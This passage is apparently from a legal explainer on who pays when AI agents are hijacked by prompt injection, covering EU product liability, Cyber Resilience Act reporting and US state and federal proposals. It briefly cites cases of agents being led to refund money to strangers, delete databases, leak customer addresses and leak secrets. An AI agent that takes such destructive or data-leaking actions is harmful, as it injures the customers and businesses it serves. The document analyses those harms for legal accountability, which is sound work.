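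- **The defect appeared later.** A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It can't do so if the defect comes from software, or from missing safety updates, that remained under its control. A hosted model usually remains under its provider's control.

A manufacturer of a defective product also owes the victim the full amount even if a third party's act contributed to the damage. The directive's introductory text gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The manufacturer may owe less if the victim was also at fault.

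A court can also order a company to disclose relevant documents once the victim has presented a plausible claim, and must presume the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. A model provider might therefore have to disclose test results that its customers have never seen.

### Which of the refund agent's losses would qualify

The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Only natural persons can claim, and property or data used for professional purposes is mostly outside its scope. Pure economic loss and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves.

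| Event | Likely covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds £400 to a stranger | No | The shop is a company, and its loss is purely financial |
| The agent deletes the shop's order database | No | The shop is a company, and the data is professional |
| The agent reveals a customer's address | No | A breach of privacy alone doesn't qualify |
| The agent deletes private photos that a customer uploaded for printing | Yes, if replacing them costs money | The data is private, and its owner is a natural person |

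Being a sole trader, and therefore a natural person, wouldn't help the shop's owner much, because the £400 would still be a purely financial loss. The directive also wouldn't cover the deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS, because they held business data.

If a hijacked home assistant turned off the heating and a frozen pipe flooded someone's flat, the owner could claim under the directive for the damaged property. The maker of the assistant and the provider of its model might both be liable. The directive puts pressure on model providers when agents control equipment in people's homes, but very little when they move a company's money.

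A customer whose address leaked could seek compensation under EU data protection law, most obviously from the shop, which decided how to use the data. The shop would have to rely on its contract or national law to recover anything from its suppliers. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025. A British shop is outside these rules, and Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the older directive, doesn't cover the £400 either.

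### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. It must also inform affected users.

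The deadline for the final report suits prompt injection fairly well, because a filter or a new restriction can count as mitigation even if the model's weakness remains. The duty to inform users could also help in cases like that of the three coding agents that leaked secrets on GitHub, where no vendor issued a public advisory. But the duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger it.

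Whether the Act covers a model depends on how the company supplies it. Remote processing counts as part of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design. OpenAI makes both the Atlas browser and the model behind it, so it would probably have to report a real attack that hijacked the browser's agent.

When Cursor's editor runs Claude, Cursor makes the product that customers install, and Anthropic designed the model and offers it to many other companies. Cursor would probably have to report an exploited flaw in its editor, but a model that Anthropic offers only through an API may not be a product under the Act. The shop's own agent is probably not covered either, because the shop uses it but doesn't sell it. It is less clear how the Act treats an open-weight model, since lawyers could disagree about whether a file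 of weights is software.

From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maker. If models count as components, application developers would have to forward reports much as Piao and colleagues recommend.

### State laws in force in the United States

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. According to DLA Piper, it applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, so it covers model providers, application developers and deployers. Air Canada's main argument would probably fail under this law.

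AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI agent acted alone, but it does not decide who pays. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to someone else's fault. If a hijacked agent in California leaked a customer's address, the shop that deployed it could blame the model, the model provider could blame the shop's missing controls, and a court would have to weigh the two arguments.

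Utah has had a narrower rule since 2024. A company accused of breaking certain consumer protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. The rule helps customers and regulators who bring cases against a deployer, but it doesn't give the deployer a claim against its supplier.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law deals mainly with catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary prompt injection that causes a model to issue an improper refund.

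### Proposals in Congress

The federal proposals below would do more to make model providers pay, but none is law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer could be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

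The bill would also bar developers from unreasonably limiting this liability in their contracts with deployers. That could help a small shop, which usually has to accept standard terms. But the shop would still have to show that the model was defective, and the developer could argue that the missing check on refund destinations was to blame.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A customer whose address leaked would seem to be a third party, but the shop may not be, because it chose to deploy the agent and has a contract with a supplier. That contract could therefore still determine who bears the shop's £400 loss, even if Congress passed the draft. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

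*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary lawsuits with two alternatives for harm by AI agents. One would give companies immunity from liability in exchange for precautions such as independent audits and published information. The other is a compensation scheme that would pay victims without proof of fault. It could repay the shop without anyone having to decide whether the model or the refund tool was to blame. But if every company paid the same contribution, neither the model provider nor the shop would save money by preventing the next hijack.
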